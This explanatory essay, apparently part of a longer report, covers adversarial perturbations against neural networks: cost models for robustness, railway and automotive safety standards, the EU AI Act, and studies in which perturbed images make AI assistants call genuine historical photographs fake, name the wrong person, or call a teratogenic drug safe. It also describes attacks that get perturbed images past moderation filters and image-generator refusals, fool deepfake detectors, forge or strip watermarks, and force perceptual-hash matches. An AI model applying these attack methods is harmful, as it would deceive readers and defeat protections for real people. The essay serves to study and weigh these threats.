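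If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition reduces to z < Ap. With 1% of inputs under attack, a robust model would then be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training adds to the cost, since Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computing. If the extra training costs $1 million, an ordinary error costs $1, and the model handles a million inputs before it is retrained, the required ratio between the two error costs rises from about 12 to about 129 at p = 1%. With 100 million inputs, it rises only to about 13. By this estimate, robust models are a poor purchase for most small companies, which fits Raff and colleagues' recommendation, but a large service can spread the training cost over more inputs.

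The same formula gives a very different result when an attack could be catastrophic. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad, so the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If an attacked error costs 100,000 times as much as an ordinary one, a robust model with the accuracy above saves money, excluding training costs, when more than about one input in 850,000 is an attack.

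Whether a robust model is worth using depends on the ratio of the harm from a successful attack to the harm from an ordinary error, so a deadly attack does not justify one by itself. If ordinary errors kill just as often, the ratio is about one, and a robust model that makes three times as many of them would cause more deaths than it prevented unless attacks were very common. Robustness is most valuable where people can catch or tolerate ordinary mistakes but an attacker can choose the one mistake that does lasting damage.

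Real robust models also fail under some attacks. If r is the share of attacks that succeed against the robust model, A − z in the formula becomes 1 − r. The original calculation implies r = 0.15. If half of all attacks succeed, the required ratios rise from about 12 and 1,180 to about 20 and 2,000. Repeated private testing raises them further. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, and the ratios would be about 50 and 5,100. If the attacker always finds a way through, the company gets no benefit from the money it spent on robustness.

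### How much the past record can tell

All these calculations depend on p, which the sceptics estimate from a record with almost no incidents. That record is a poor guide to systems that companies have deployed since. Apruzzese and colleagues published their search in 2022, before large numbers of people were asking Grok to check claims and photographs. Attackers had little reason then to perturb images to fool an assistant, because hardly anyone used one.

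The record may also miss attacks that happened, because a victim who gets a wrong answer about a normal-looking photograph will probably assume the model made a mistake. An attack that didn't use gradients could still have been computed, since an attacker can search by trial and error instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises this possibility for malware detection.

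We could learn little from even a complete record of attacks if few systems had been exposed. If investigators followed 1,000 systems for five years and found no attacks, a standard statistical rule would let them be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below about 3 in 5,000 per system. With 100,000 such systems in use today, there could be about 60 attacks a year at that rate, even if attackers had no more reason to strike than before.

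The random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend for setting an upper limit on p have a similar problem. Auditors can see that a model was wrong, but often can't tell whether someone caused the error on purpose. Since a model with 95% accuracy is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, an audit may show only that attacks make up no more than roughly 5% of all inputs. That limit is far too loose to decide a case that depends on whether p is above or below one in 850,000.

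None of this means that p is high. Someone who expects attacks still has to explain why a perturbation would serve the attacker better than stealing a password or knocking down a stop sign. But perturbations can become the better choice as defenders close the easier routes. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial examples to become the cheapest option eventually if companies improve only their standard security and their models' accuracy. They advise governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to assess their systems now and make those most at risk more robust.

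## The view that harm depends on the system around the network

People who fear attacks and people who doubt the threat disagree largely about how often attacks will happen. Safety engineers instead start by asking what a wrong output would lead to, whatever caused it.

A network could use video from a camera above a railway level crossing to report whether the tracks are clear. As with the misread X-ray, an error does no harm if a person catches it, in this case a signaller who looks at the same video and sees the car that the network missed. If the network's report sets the signal directly, the same error can cause a collision. Software can also compensate for an error. For example, a car that stores the signs it has detected may be unaffected if its network misses one of them a moment later.

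Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* that the same weakness can cause a slight discrepancy in one application and deaths in another. They divide robustness into security against attackers and reliability under changing conditions when nobody is attacking. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) add in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks have different origins but often the same consequences. For example, a train could hit a car that its network failed to detect because of either snow or a perturbation.

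Weather can also make an attack easier. The formula Shafique and colleagues give for an adversarial example includes noise already present in the environment, so the attacker only has to supply the rest of the change. In the earlier example of a single-neuron classifier, the picture of a cat had a score of 500m. If fog had already lowered the score to 100m, the attacker would need a change only a fifth as large.

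### Why ordinary disturbances may do more harm

Bad weather can cause a network to make errors every year without any attack. Suppose a railway uses a network to detect obstacles on its crossings, and 20,000 times a year there is an obstacle on a crossing as a train approaches. Fog, heavy snow or glare affects 5% of these cases, and the network then misses 1.6% of the obstacles. In good conditions it misses 0.02%. It therefore misses 16 obstacles a year in bad conditions and about 4 in good ones, so attackers would have to succeed 16 times a year to cause as many misses as bad weather. Real systems also have trouble with weather, and US regulators have investigated crashes of partly automated cars in glare and fog.

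The invented figures show why a rare attack can matter less than a common disturbance, but they don't include how many people each error endangers. An attacker, unlike fog, can wait for a full train. If that train carries ten times as many people as the average train, two successful attacks a year would endanger more people than the weather does.

### How road-vehicle standards rate a hazard

Carmakers have a formal method for this kind of reasoning in ISO 26262, the international standard for preventing harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it in three ways:

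- Severity runs from 0, for no injuries, to 3, for injuries that are likely to kill.
- Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and rates how common the driving situation is. A situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time gets a 4.
- Controllability runs from 0 to 3 and rates how well the driver or others could still prevent the harm. A 3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could.

If none of the ratings is zero, the level in the standard's table depends only on their sum. A total of 10 puts the hazard in level D, which requires the strictest development and testing, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 correspond to levels C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A malfunction that turns the steering wheel sharply at motorway speed would get 3, 4 and 3, and therefore level D. At walking speed in a car park, the same malfunction might get 1, 4 and 1, and therefore need only ordinary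 quality management.

Exposure rates how likely the driving situation is, not how likely the malfunction is. This works for accidents, because a malfunction rarely coincides with a rare situation. But an attacker can create the rare situation or wait for it. A deadly and uncontrollable hazard with an exposure of 1 falls in level A, but level D would be more realistic if someone can create the situation at will.

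A network can also cause harm when every component works as designed and the software has no bugs. For example, it may miss a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers handle such cases under a companion standard, ISO 21448. They look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, test the car in them, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They must also search for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of yet.

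ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434, so the standard that applies to a perturbation can depend on the intent behind it. A sticker that a child puts on a road sign for fun is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but the same sticker is a matter for the security team if an attacker put it there to cause a crash. A carmaker whose safety and security teams don't talk to each other could easily fail to assign the problem to either.

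### What turns an error into a catastrophe

Whether a wrong output ends in catastrophe depends on six conditions, though a catastrophe doesn't need all of them.

Errors in a neural network can cause severe harm only if the system around it controls something that can kill or cause large-scale damage, such as a train, a chemical valve or a city's water supply. A network that sorts holiday photographs cannot cause such harm, however often it errs.

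Some harm cannot be reversed. A bank can refund a wrong payment, even a large one, but nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has read it. Designers can make some errors reversible, for example by having a payment system hold large transfers for a day so that the bank can correct a mistake that would otherwise be final.

A human supervisor can't always prevent an accident, because there may be too little time to intervene. A train travelling at 100 km/h that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 40 seconds and 550 metres to stop. A driver who first sees a car on the crossing from 300 metres away can reduce the force of the collision but not prevent it. A person supervising a machine also needs time to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do.

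A network's error reaches the outside world if there is no independent check on it, either because nothing else examines the same facts or because whatever examines them fails for the same reason. A signaller who checks the network's reports against video may stop looking at the video after approving thousands of correct reports, and then no longer provides a check.

If every crossing in a country uses the same network, a perturbation that works at one crossing will probably work at the others. A snowstorm can also affect hundreds of crossings within an hour. Twenty collisions at once may overwhelm rescue services that could cope with one. The sceptics' formula averages the harm per input, so it treats a thousand errors in one minute like a thousand errors spread over a year.

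**Someone with a motive to attack** can bring the other conditions together on purpose, for example by striking when the train is full and the signaller is busy. Accidents can happen without a motive. An extortionist, a terrorist or a hostile state might want to attack a crossing, but hardly anyone has a reason to attack a machine that sorts apples.

### Two sensors that fail together

The missing independent check is the hardest of these conditions to recognise, because several checks can look independent when they are not. Suppose the railway installs two sensors at every crossing, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same obstacle about one time in a million, which is about once in 50 years if there are 20,000 obstacles a year.

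Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as ice on the mast that holds them. The shared cause accounts for one miss in 10,000 obstacles, and the remaining misses, at 9 in 10,000 per sensor, still coincide by chance now and then:

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001008

Both sensors now miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 times, or twice a year. A dependence that looks minor has made joint failures a hundred times as frequent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the ice, so mounting the two sensors on separate, heated masts would help a lot, while buying better sensors or adding a third to the same mast would help very little.

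Two sensors can be more likely to fail together even if no single event blinds both. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two cameras each miss 1.6% of obstacles in bad weather (5% of cases) and 0.02% in good weather. If their misses are independent in any given weather, they fail together in 0.05 × 0.016² + 0.95 × 0.0002² of cases, or about 13 in a million. That is 13 times the figure an engineer would get by multiplying their average miss rates, because bad weather affects both cameras at once. Pairing a camera with a radar would work better, since fog hardly affects radar.

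Testing is unlikely to reveal the mistake in advance. Each sensor misses about 20 obstacles a year, so the railway can soon estimate how reliable each one is on its own. But to be 95% confident that both fail together less than once in a million times, the railway would need to observe about three million obstacles without both sensors missing the same one, which would take 150 years. The one-in-a-million figure therefore rests almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

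An attacker has good reason to look for a shared cause of failure. Suppose he can fool either sensor in 30% of attempts. If he has to fool them separately and at the same moment, he succeeds in only 9% of attempts, and with three sensors in fewer than 3%. But if a single network combines the data from all the sensors and he can fool that network 30% of the time, he succeeds at that rate however many sensors there are. Other shared causes include a common image encoder, the same training data, or one server that sends software updates to every crossing. The figure of twice a year applies only to accidents, because an attacker who can produce the shared cause doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance.

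### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, also classifies systems by their use. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that one way is through Annex I, a list of product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside assessment before it goes on sale. The other way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, schools and training, hiring and management of staff, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, and the courts. Some systems in these areas are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk.

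The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them robust. The fourth paragraph says a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. The fifth paragraph covers attacks, and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples). Neither paragraph sets a perturbation budget or a maximum error rate, so much will depend on future technical standards.

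The European Commission's examples in *Critical Infrastructure* largely follow the safety engineers' reasoning. The Commission classes a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic data. It also excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because the pipeline's existing safety systems keep working independently of the tool.

Some of the Commission's other examples are less convincing. It does not consider a system high-risk if it only warns a grid control centre of coming outages, and notes that a false warning does not create an outage. But a missed warning could contribute to one if the operators have come to rely on the system. The Commission also accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect the electricity supply, yet does not class forecasting systems of this kind as high-risk because the link to the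 harm is indirect. The draft guidance is stricter for employment. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification there depends on the system's actual influence, and having a person formally make the final decision may not be enough to keep the system out of the high-risk class. The same test would suit a control room, where an operator may approve whatever the system recommends.

Annex III takes little account of the attacker's motive. According to the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*, its biometrics entry covers remote identification of people but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A face check that opens a bank account is an obvious target for a thief, but this entry does not make it high-risk.

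The robustness duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

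Even then, many systems will be exempt. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives the company a reason not to change the design, even if researchers later find a perturbation that defeats it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

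Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, two of the products in which an error is most likely to kill. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to the part of Annex I that covers them, and the amendment has moved machinery there too. The Commission must write the Act's requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, and must take those requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules.

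### Whether a system can be safe around an unpredictable part

The main objection to this view is that engineers can't build a safe system around a network without knowing how the network will fail. A valve can stick open or stick closed, and its manufacturer can measure how often each happens. Nobody can list a network's failures this way, because the inputs that cause them are too numerous and often look harmless to people. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concedes that people usually can't understand why a network makes its predictions, so they can't be entirely sure that it works correctly even when nobody attacks it.

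The review nevertheless doesn't reject the use of networks, noting that human perception and judgement are also error-prone, open to manipulation and hard to predict. Since attackers may get around any single defence designed for AI, it recommends combining measures at several levels, from the network itself to the computer system around it. It also suggests splitting a task into smaller ones that are easier to monitor.

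Engineers following this advice can keep the signal at red unless both the crossing camera and a second device, such as a wire loop in the road that senses metal, find the crossing clear. They don't need to predict which pictures will fool the camera, because the loop would keep the signal at red if the camera missed a car. But the loop can't sense pedestrians, so nothing would catch the camera's mistake if it missed one. In general, this solution works only if something other than the network can detect the same danger.

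The comparison with people also has a weakness. A thousand copies of a network will all make the same mistake when given the same misleading input, but two signallers seldom make the same mistake at the same moment. This variation is part of why railways can cope with unpredictable staff.

The solution also needs a safe state that the system can fall back on, and using it has drawbacks. If an obstacle is present at one train passage in 10,000, the 20,000 obstacles in the example correspond to 200 million passages a year. A false alarm at one passage in 1,000 would stop 200,000 trains needlessly, and staff might start to override the signal. An attacker who can no longer cause a collision could still trigger false alarms and halt the traffic. For a railway, that is probably a good trade, because halted traffic does much less harm than a collision. An aircraft in flight can't stop when its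 sensors disagree, so it needs a backup that can keep flying it.

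## Whether perturbations can make false information credible

A perturbation helps a liar mainly when somebody checks the picture, since a false caption is enough to deceive readers who don't check. Many people now check pictures with a neural network, by asking an AI assistant, running a detector of synthetic pictures, looking for a watermark or relying on a platform's filter. If a perturbation misleads that network, the check supports the falsehood.

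### Genuine photographs that assistants call fake

Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They perturbed each photograph, within a budget of 8/255, so that its embedding resembled that of the words "fake news". They then asked six models whether each photograph was authentic, five times per photograph, which gave 40 answers per model.

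A phrase can serve as the target because CLIP, the public network behind these attacks, computes embeddings for text as well as pictures. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the altered picture x* that solves

x* = argmaxₓ Σᵢ sim(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(t)), with no value of x more than ε away from the original

Here t is the target, and each fᵢ is one version of CLIP. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An assistant whose encoder resembles CLIP closely enough then answers as if it had been given the target.

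The table gives the results, together with those of a second test, on public figures.

| Model | Called a genuine historical photograph fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
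| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Across the six models, 167 of 240 answers (70%) called a genuine photograph fake. For seven of the eight photographs, every model made this mistake at least once in five attempts. The answers also varied between attempts, so two readers who ask the same assistant about the same photograph may get opposite answers.

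These rates are less certain than 240 answers might suggest, because the researchers picked the eight photographs by hand and asking again about the same photograph adds little information about others. The published table also has no column for the unaltered photographs, so readers can't subtract the mistakes the models would have made anyway.

A model that calls a perturbed photograph altered is partly right, because someone has altered it. In another of the paper's tests, models given a portrait and its perturbed copy side by side correctly picked out the perturbed one from its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore come from the noise and not from the resemblance to "fake news". Perturbing the same photographs towards a neutral phrase would separate the two causes. The paper also defines success in one place as calling the event fake and in another as calling the image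 fake. An assistant that answered "this copy has been altered, but the landing happened" would do little damage. ChatGPT, however, called the event itself fake when given the perturbed photograph of 11 September.

### People, medicines and products

In the test on public figures, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities and politicians so that each resembled each of the other nine, producing 90 pictures. The targeted success rate is the one that matters to a slanderer, while the far higher untargeted rate helps someone who only wants to hide who is in a picture. Alterations succeeded more often between people of the same gender, and least often, at 23%, when men were altered to resemble women, though ten people are too few for firm conclusions about such differences.

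The two perturbed news articles mentioned earlier were screenshots. When shown the report about a drug arrest, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Elon Musk as the suspect in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick named neither Musk nor the real suspect. The obituary's headline included the dead actor's name, but every model except Llama answered "Musk" each time.

Printed text nevertheless limits these attacks. When the researchers perturbed only the photograph in an article, the attack failed on every model. It also failed when the question drew attention to the words. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, found the full article on the web and gave the right name. A reader can therefore defeat some of these attacks by asking a different question, even without knowing about them.

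In the most alarming result, Zhang and colleagues reversed the painkiller attack described earlier and altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. ChatGPT described it as safe. Five other models did the same in each of five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and warned against it. As with the painkiller, the attack needed a budget of 32/255 because of the text on the packaging. The test used a single picture, so it shows that the error is possible but not how common it would be.

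Sellers have a more obvious motive to mislead shopping assistants. All the models tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but all of them switched when the cheaper watch's photograph was altered to resemble a Rolex. A smaller change, of 4/255, was enough to sabotage a product. It made an Apple Watch resemble a toy made of candy, and most models then preferred a cheaper Samsung. A change of that size almost never got a model to name a chosen celebrity. Sabotage is easier because many different misreadings make a product look worse, while only one produces the chosen name.

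### Whether newer models resist

Zhang and colleagues tested models from early 2026 and before. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues attacked five newer models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. The success rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. Their perturbation budget was 16/255, twice what Zhang and colleagues normally used.

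Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, found that their attack succeeded more often with a larger perturbation budget. On six commercial models, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The alterations also reduced accuracy on specific questions about the pictures' content from 60.7% to 16.1%.

Both groups counted an attack as successful if another language model judged the attacked model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target to be similar enough. A description can pass that test with some details wrong, and neither group asked whether an event was real. Their results are good evidence that newer models still misread altered pictures, but they don't measure how often models call genuine photographs fake.

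Some newer models resist some attacks better than older models do. In *On Success and Simplicity*, models had to judge whether a text matched a picture after an attacker had altered both. One older attack succeeded in 69% of cases against GPT-4.1 nano and in 33% against the newer GPT-5 nano.

Longer reasoning did not reliably prevent these attacks either. When Nie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason at length before answering, the attack success rate rose from 64% to 70%. One likely explanation is that the extra reasoning starts from the same misread image. JPEG compression, which websites use to shrink image files, also gave little protection. Jia and colleagues found that a common level of compression lowered the average attack success rate on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

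### Detectors of synthetic pictures

A reader who doesn't trust a general assistant can turn to a detector, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. The detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 and labels it synthetic if the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker who can work out which pixel changes lower the score can get a fake accepted as real. Changes in the opposite direction raise the score and can get a real picture labeled synthetic.

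*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) describes a real hoax in which a 17-year-old invented a candidate for the US Congress and gave him a generated face. A leading detector rated the face 87% likely to be fake, but after an invisible change to the image, it rated the face 99% likely to be real.

In their white-box tests, they moved some colour values by a single step out of 255. Changing 1% of the pixels this way got half of the fakes accepted as real, and changing 4% got nine in ten accepted. Getting half of the real pictures rejected was harder and took just under 7% of the pixels, perhaps because wiping out the faint traces that a generator leaves is easier than imitating them. Even the 7% change is far too small for anyone to see.

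The detector was more fragile than ordinary classifiers. An object classifier of the same design needed a distortion more than 16 times as large before its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. This fits the task, since a detector that relies on tiny pixel patterns will also react to tiny changes in them. Carlini and Farid also succeeded with a black-box attack, which doesn't require access to the detector. Before the attack, the detector scored a fake picture higher than a real one 95% of the time. The attack reduced this to 22%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

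Detectors have changed since 2020, but perturbations can still fool them. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a public collection of 216,000 perturbed pictures, a fifth made from real photographs and the rest from generated ones. They computed the perturbations against seven detectors at once, then tested them on others, all of which performed worse. Some pictures also got past commercial services. One was a generated picture from 2023 that had briefly affected the stock market. After perturbation, a commercial detector's verdict on it changed from 70% fake to 91% real. The collection contains no compressed copies because the researchers wanted the worst case. Compression on a social network might weaken some of the perturbations.

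*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Youssef, 2026) found that most of seven recent detectors still lose a lot of accuracy under attack. The best got 81.9% right, and an added defence raised that to 97.15%. The defence examines statistical features of the image that current attacks leave largely unchanged. Attackers who know about the defence have a reason to change those features, so the higher figure may not hold against future attacks.

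Attacks have also sharply reduced the accuracy of some detectors of synthetic audio, in one example from 98% to 26%, according to the review *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI* (2025). The review also reports that many proposed detectors have never been thoroughly tested under attack. A detector's advertised accuracy may therefore hold only when nobody is trying to deceive it.

### Watermarks in generated pictures

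A watermark is a faint pattern that the company running an image generator hides in each picture, and that a matching detector can later recognise. *MarkNull* (2026) names DeepMind's SynthID as a prominent commercial example. Because the pattern has to be invisible, a watermark is itself a small change to the picture, and another small change can interfere with it.

A survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), distinguishes resistance to removal from resistance to forgery. Removing a watermark takes away the evidence that a picture was generated, while forging one makes a genuine photograph appear to come from a generator. The survey reports that compression, noise and similar disturbances make watermarks harder to read but seldom erase them. Deliberate attacks are more effective, though they sometimes reduce picture quality.

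Removing a watermark may not require a computed perturbation. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) reports that AI editing tools can remove invisible watermarks without noticeably changing the picture. A missing watermark is weak evidence of a picture's origin, since the picture could be a photograph, the output of a generator that adds no watermark, or a generated picture that was later edited with such a tool.

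Watermarks can also be forged, which is the less familiar danger. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi et al., 2025) shows that watermarks can be transferred from one picture to another for several systems that mark finished pictures. A minister photographed taking a bribe could add a forged watermark to the photograph to "prove" that it was AI-generated. The forged watermark may be more persuasive than a detector's result, because people tend to treat a watermark as a signature rather than an estimate.

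A watermark that is hard to remove may still be easy to forge, and vice versa. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) examined watermarks for generators that build a picture piece by piece. Several were removable but fairly hard to forge. Another, BitMark, resisted removal by all but the best-informed attackers, yet even uninformed ones could forge it. Its designers wanted to help AI companies keep synthetic pictures out of their training data, so a forged mark on a real photograph would make a company discard it.

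Removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), detectors trained on six removal methods recognised at least 99% of the processed pictures, with a target of falsely flagging 1% of clean ones. That is impressive in a laboratory, where processed pictures are plentiful. But on a platform with a million clean pictures and 1,000 processed ones, the same rates would produce 990 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. Moderators could use the flags to choose which pictures to examine, but they would be a bad basis for public labels. A flag also wouldn't show whether a picture's content is true, since honest people edit pictures too.

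### Moderation and automated fact-checking

Platforms use neural networks to keep out violent, sexual or illegal pictures. Nie and colleagues tested two models on unsafe pictures from four categories. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the originals as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the perturbed copies. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 65.7% of the originals and 1.0% of the copies. The models often supported the wrong verdict by describing a harmless scene. For example, a violent picture was described as people walking past a wall. A moderator who read only the description would notice nothing odd.

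Zhang and colleagues got similar results with commercial services. Two filters flagged ten explicit pictures with high confidence but let through all 100 perturbed versions of them. Three image generators refused to edit the originals but accepted between 70% and 100% of the perturbed versions, depending on the generator and the target.

Failures of rules that protect real people matter more for information integrity. Google's image generator refused every request to show a public figure in an invented scene, but accepted 86% of the same requests when the supplied photograph was perturbed. With perturbed photographs, Grok's image generator accepted 81% of requests for sexualised edits of women, all of which it otherwise refused. Misreading the photograph affected whether the generator accepted it much more than what it produced. Most of the sampled outputs from the first test depicted the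 public figure accurately, and the rest still resembled them. An invisible change to the input can therefore help produce a fake picture that can circulate without being perturbed itself.

Automated fact-checkers commonly identify what a picture contains or where it appeared before, and then search for reports about it. Perturbations can make the first step fail. They can mislead reverse image search, as the earlier example of Trump and Musk showed. Google, Yandex and Bing also returned only generic results for a perturbed photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of any of their altered pictures is enough to mislead such a search.

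Searching for the claim in words avoids this problem. Another possible safeguard is a cryptographic record that ties a photograph to the camera that took it. This would help defend a real photograph against claims that it is synthetic, if the camera supports such records and the record survives editing and reposting.

### When a plain lie is cheaper

The sceptics' objection is particularly strong here, because false information can be credible without perturbations. Anyone can write a false caption in seconds, and a modern generator produces a convincing scene in less than a minute. The generated picture that affected the stock market in 2023 had not been perturbed, and it had its effect even though people quickly exposed it as a fake. Unperturbed fakes may also get past detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues found that most published detectors did badly on the ordinary pictures in their collection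 before retraining on similar ones. Moderation can fail without perturbations too, since GPT-5.5 missed almost a quarter of the unperturbed unsafe pictures.

Perturbing a picture takes only modest extra effort, though. The most effective version of Nie and colleagues' attack takes about four minutes per picture on one high-end consumer graphics card. The attacker also needs some technical skill, at least until somebody packages the method as a tool. Even this effort is pointless for a rumour that will spread among people who already want to believe it, because hardly any of them will check.

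A perturbation can help a false claim when it defeats a check that would otherwise expose the claim. Suppose someone posts a ten-year-old photograph of a flood and says the flood happened yesterday. A reverse image search would normally find older copies and expose the false caption within minutes. If the photograph also carries a perturbation that makes the search return unrelated pictures, the caption will take longer to disprove.

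Perturbations can also help discredit true pictures, which no new fake can replace. A company that wants to discredit a photograph of its waste pipe can claim that the picture is synthetic, as politicians and companies already do. If it also circulates a perturbed copy, readers who ask an AI assistant about it may get the same claim from a seemingly neutral source. But the photographer still has the original, and anyone who shows it to the same assistant has a good chance of getting the right answer. The attack should work best in the first hours and on pictures that few people have a clean copy of.

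An attacker gains least when other evidence can quickly confirm or refute the claim, as with a claim that a famous person has died, or when readers never use an assistant or a detector.

### From a model's error to a reader's belief

All the success rates above are based on networks' outputs, not on whether people changed their minds. This kind of deception requires several other things besides a model's error.

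The harm from a perturbed image can depend more on how many people read a wrong answer about it than on which model gives the answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people see a perturbed photograph, 2% of them ask an assistant about it, the assistant is wrong 70% of the time, and one in ten people who get the wrong answer believe it. Then 140 people are misled. If the assistant instead posts a wrong reply publicly below the photograph and half of all viewers read it, 5,000 are misled. Switching from the most resistant model in the historical test to the least resistant would multiply the number of people misled by less than three, whereas about 36 times as many people read the wrong answer in the second case as in the first. Measuring model error more precisely will therefore not be enough to determine how much harm such attacks do.

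The one-in-ten figure is the hardest to guess. Some readers already agree with the false claim and others know enough to reject it, so the assistant's answer doesn't change what they believe. Others may believe the claim briefly, until someone corrects them. People who have heard of such attacks could also stop believing assistants that are right.

An experiment could measure this directly by randomly assigning people to see different versions of the same post. One group would see the altered picture with the assistant's false answer, a second the same picture with only a false caption, and a third the original picture with a correct answer. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the assistant's authority adds to the credibility of a false claim, which is what Zhang and colleagues and the sceptics disagree about. Asking the same people again a week later, after a correction, would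 show how much of the effect lasts.

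## Whether perturbations expose private data or protect it

The same kind of perturbation can get a violent picture past a platform's filter or keep a person's face out of a search engine. Whether it harms privacy or protects it depends on whose pictures the software examines and who alters them. Governments and technology companies have proposed searching private photographs for known images of child sexual abuse, and errors in that search can expose innocent people. Face-search companies collect photographs from the web without asking the people in them, who may want the search to make errors.

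### How a perceptual hash works

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. A cryptographic hash, which software uses to check that nobody has altered a file, changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash is the same or similar for pictures that look alike, so a company can compare the hashes of its users' pictures with those of known abuse images and find copies that someone has resized or compressed.

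Apple's NeuralHash, which the company presented in 2021, computes such a code with a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. The network turns a picture into an embedding z of 128 numbers. Apple also fixed 96 flat boundaries through the space of embeddings, each defined by its own list of 128 numbers, bᵢ. Each boundary supplies one bit of the code:

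hᵢ = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise

Similar pictures have similar embeddings, which fall on the same side of most boundaries, so their codes mostly agree. The distance between two codes is the share of bits that differ. An attacker who can move a picture's embedding across chosen boundaries can choose which bits of its code change.

Apple planned to compute the codes on the user's device before photographs went to iCloud storage, an approach called client-side scanning. Once an account reached a minimum number of matches, Apple could have decrypted the matching pictures, reviewed them and reported the user. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and that Apple has not disclosed its current purpose.

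### Hidden pictures and forced matches

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and ran white-box attacks on it. To test whether a harmless picture could match a listed one, they used 20,580 photographs of dogs in place of the list. They then altered 10,000 other pictures to try to give each exactly the same code as one of the dogs, and succeeded with 90.81% of them, including a photograph of a protest march.

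These changes were larger than in most of the attacks described so far. The largest change to any colour value in a picture averaged about 40 out of 255, five times the common budget of 8/255, and some pictures had conspicuous patches of colour. These visible changes may not matter much to an attacker, because the recipient has never seen the original picture.

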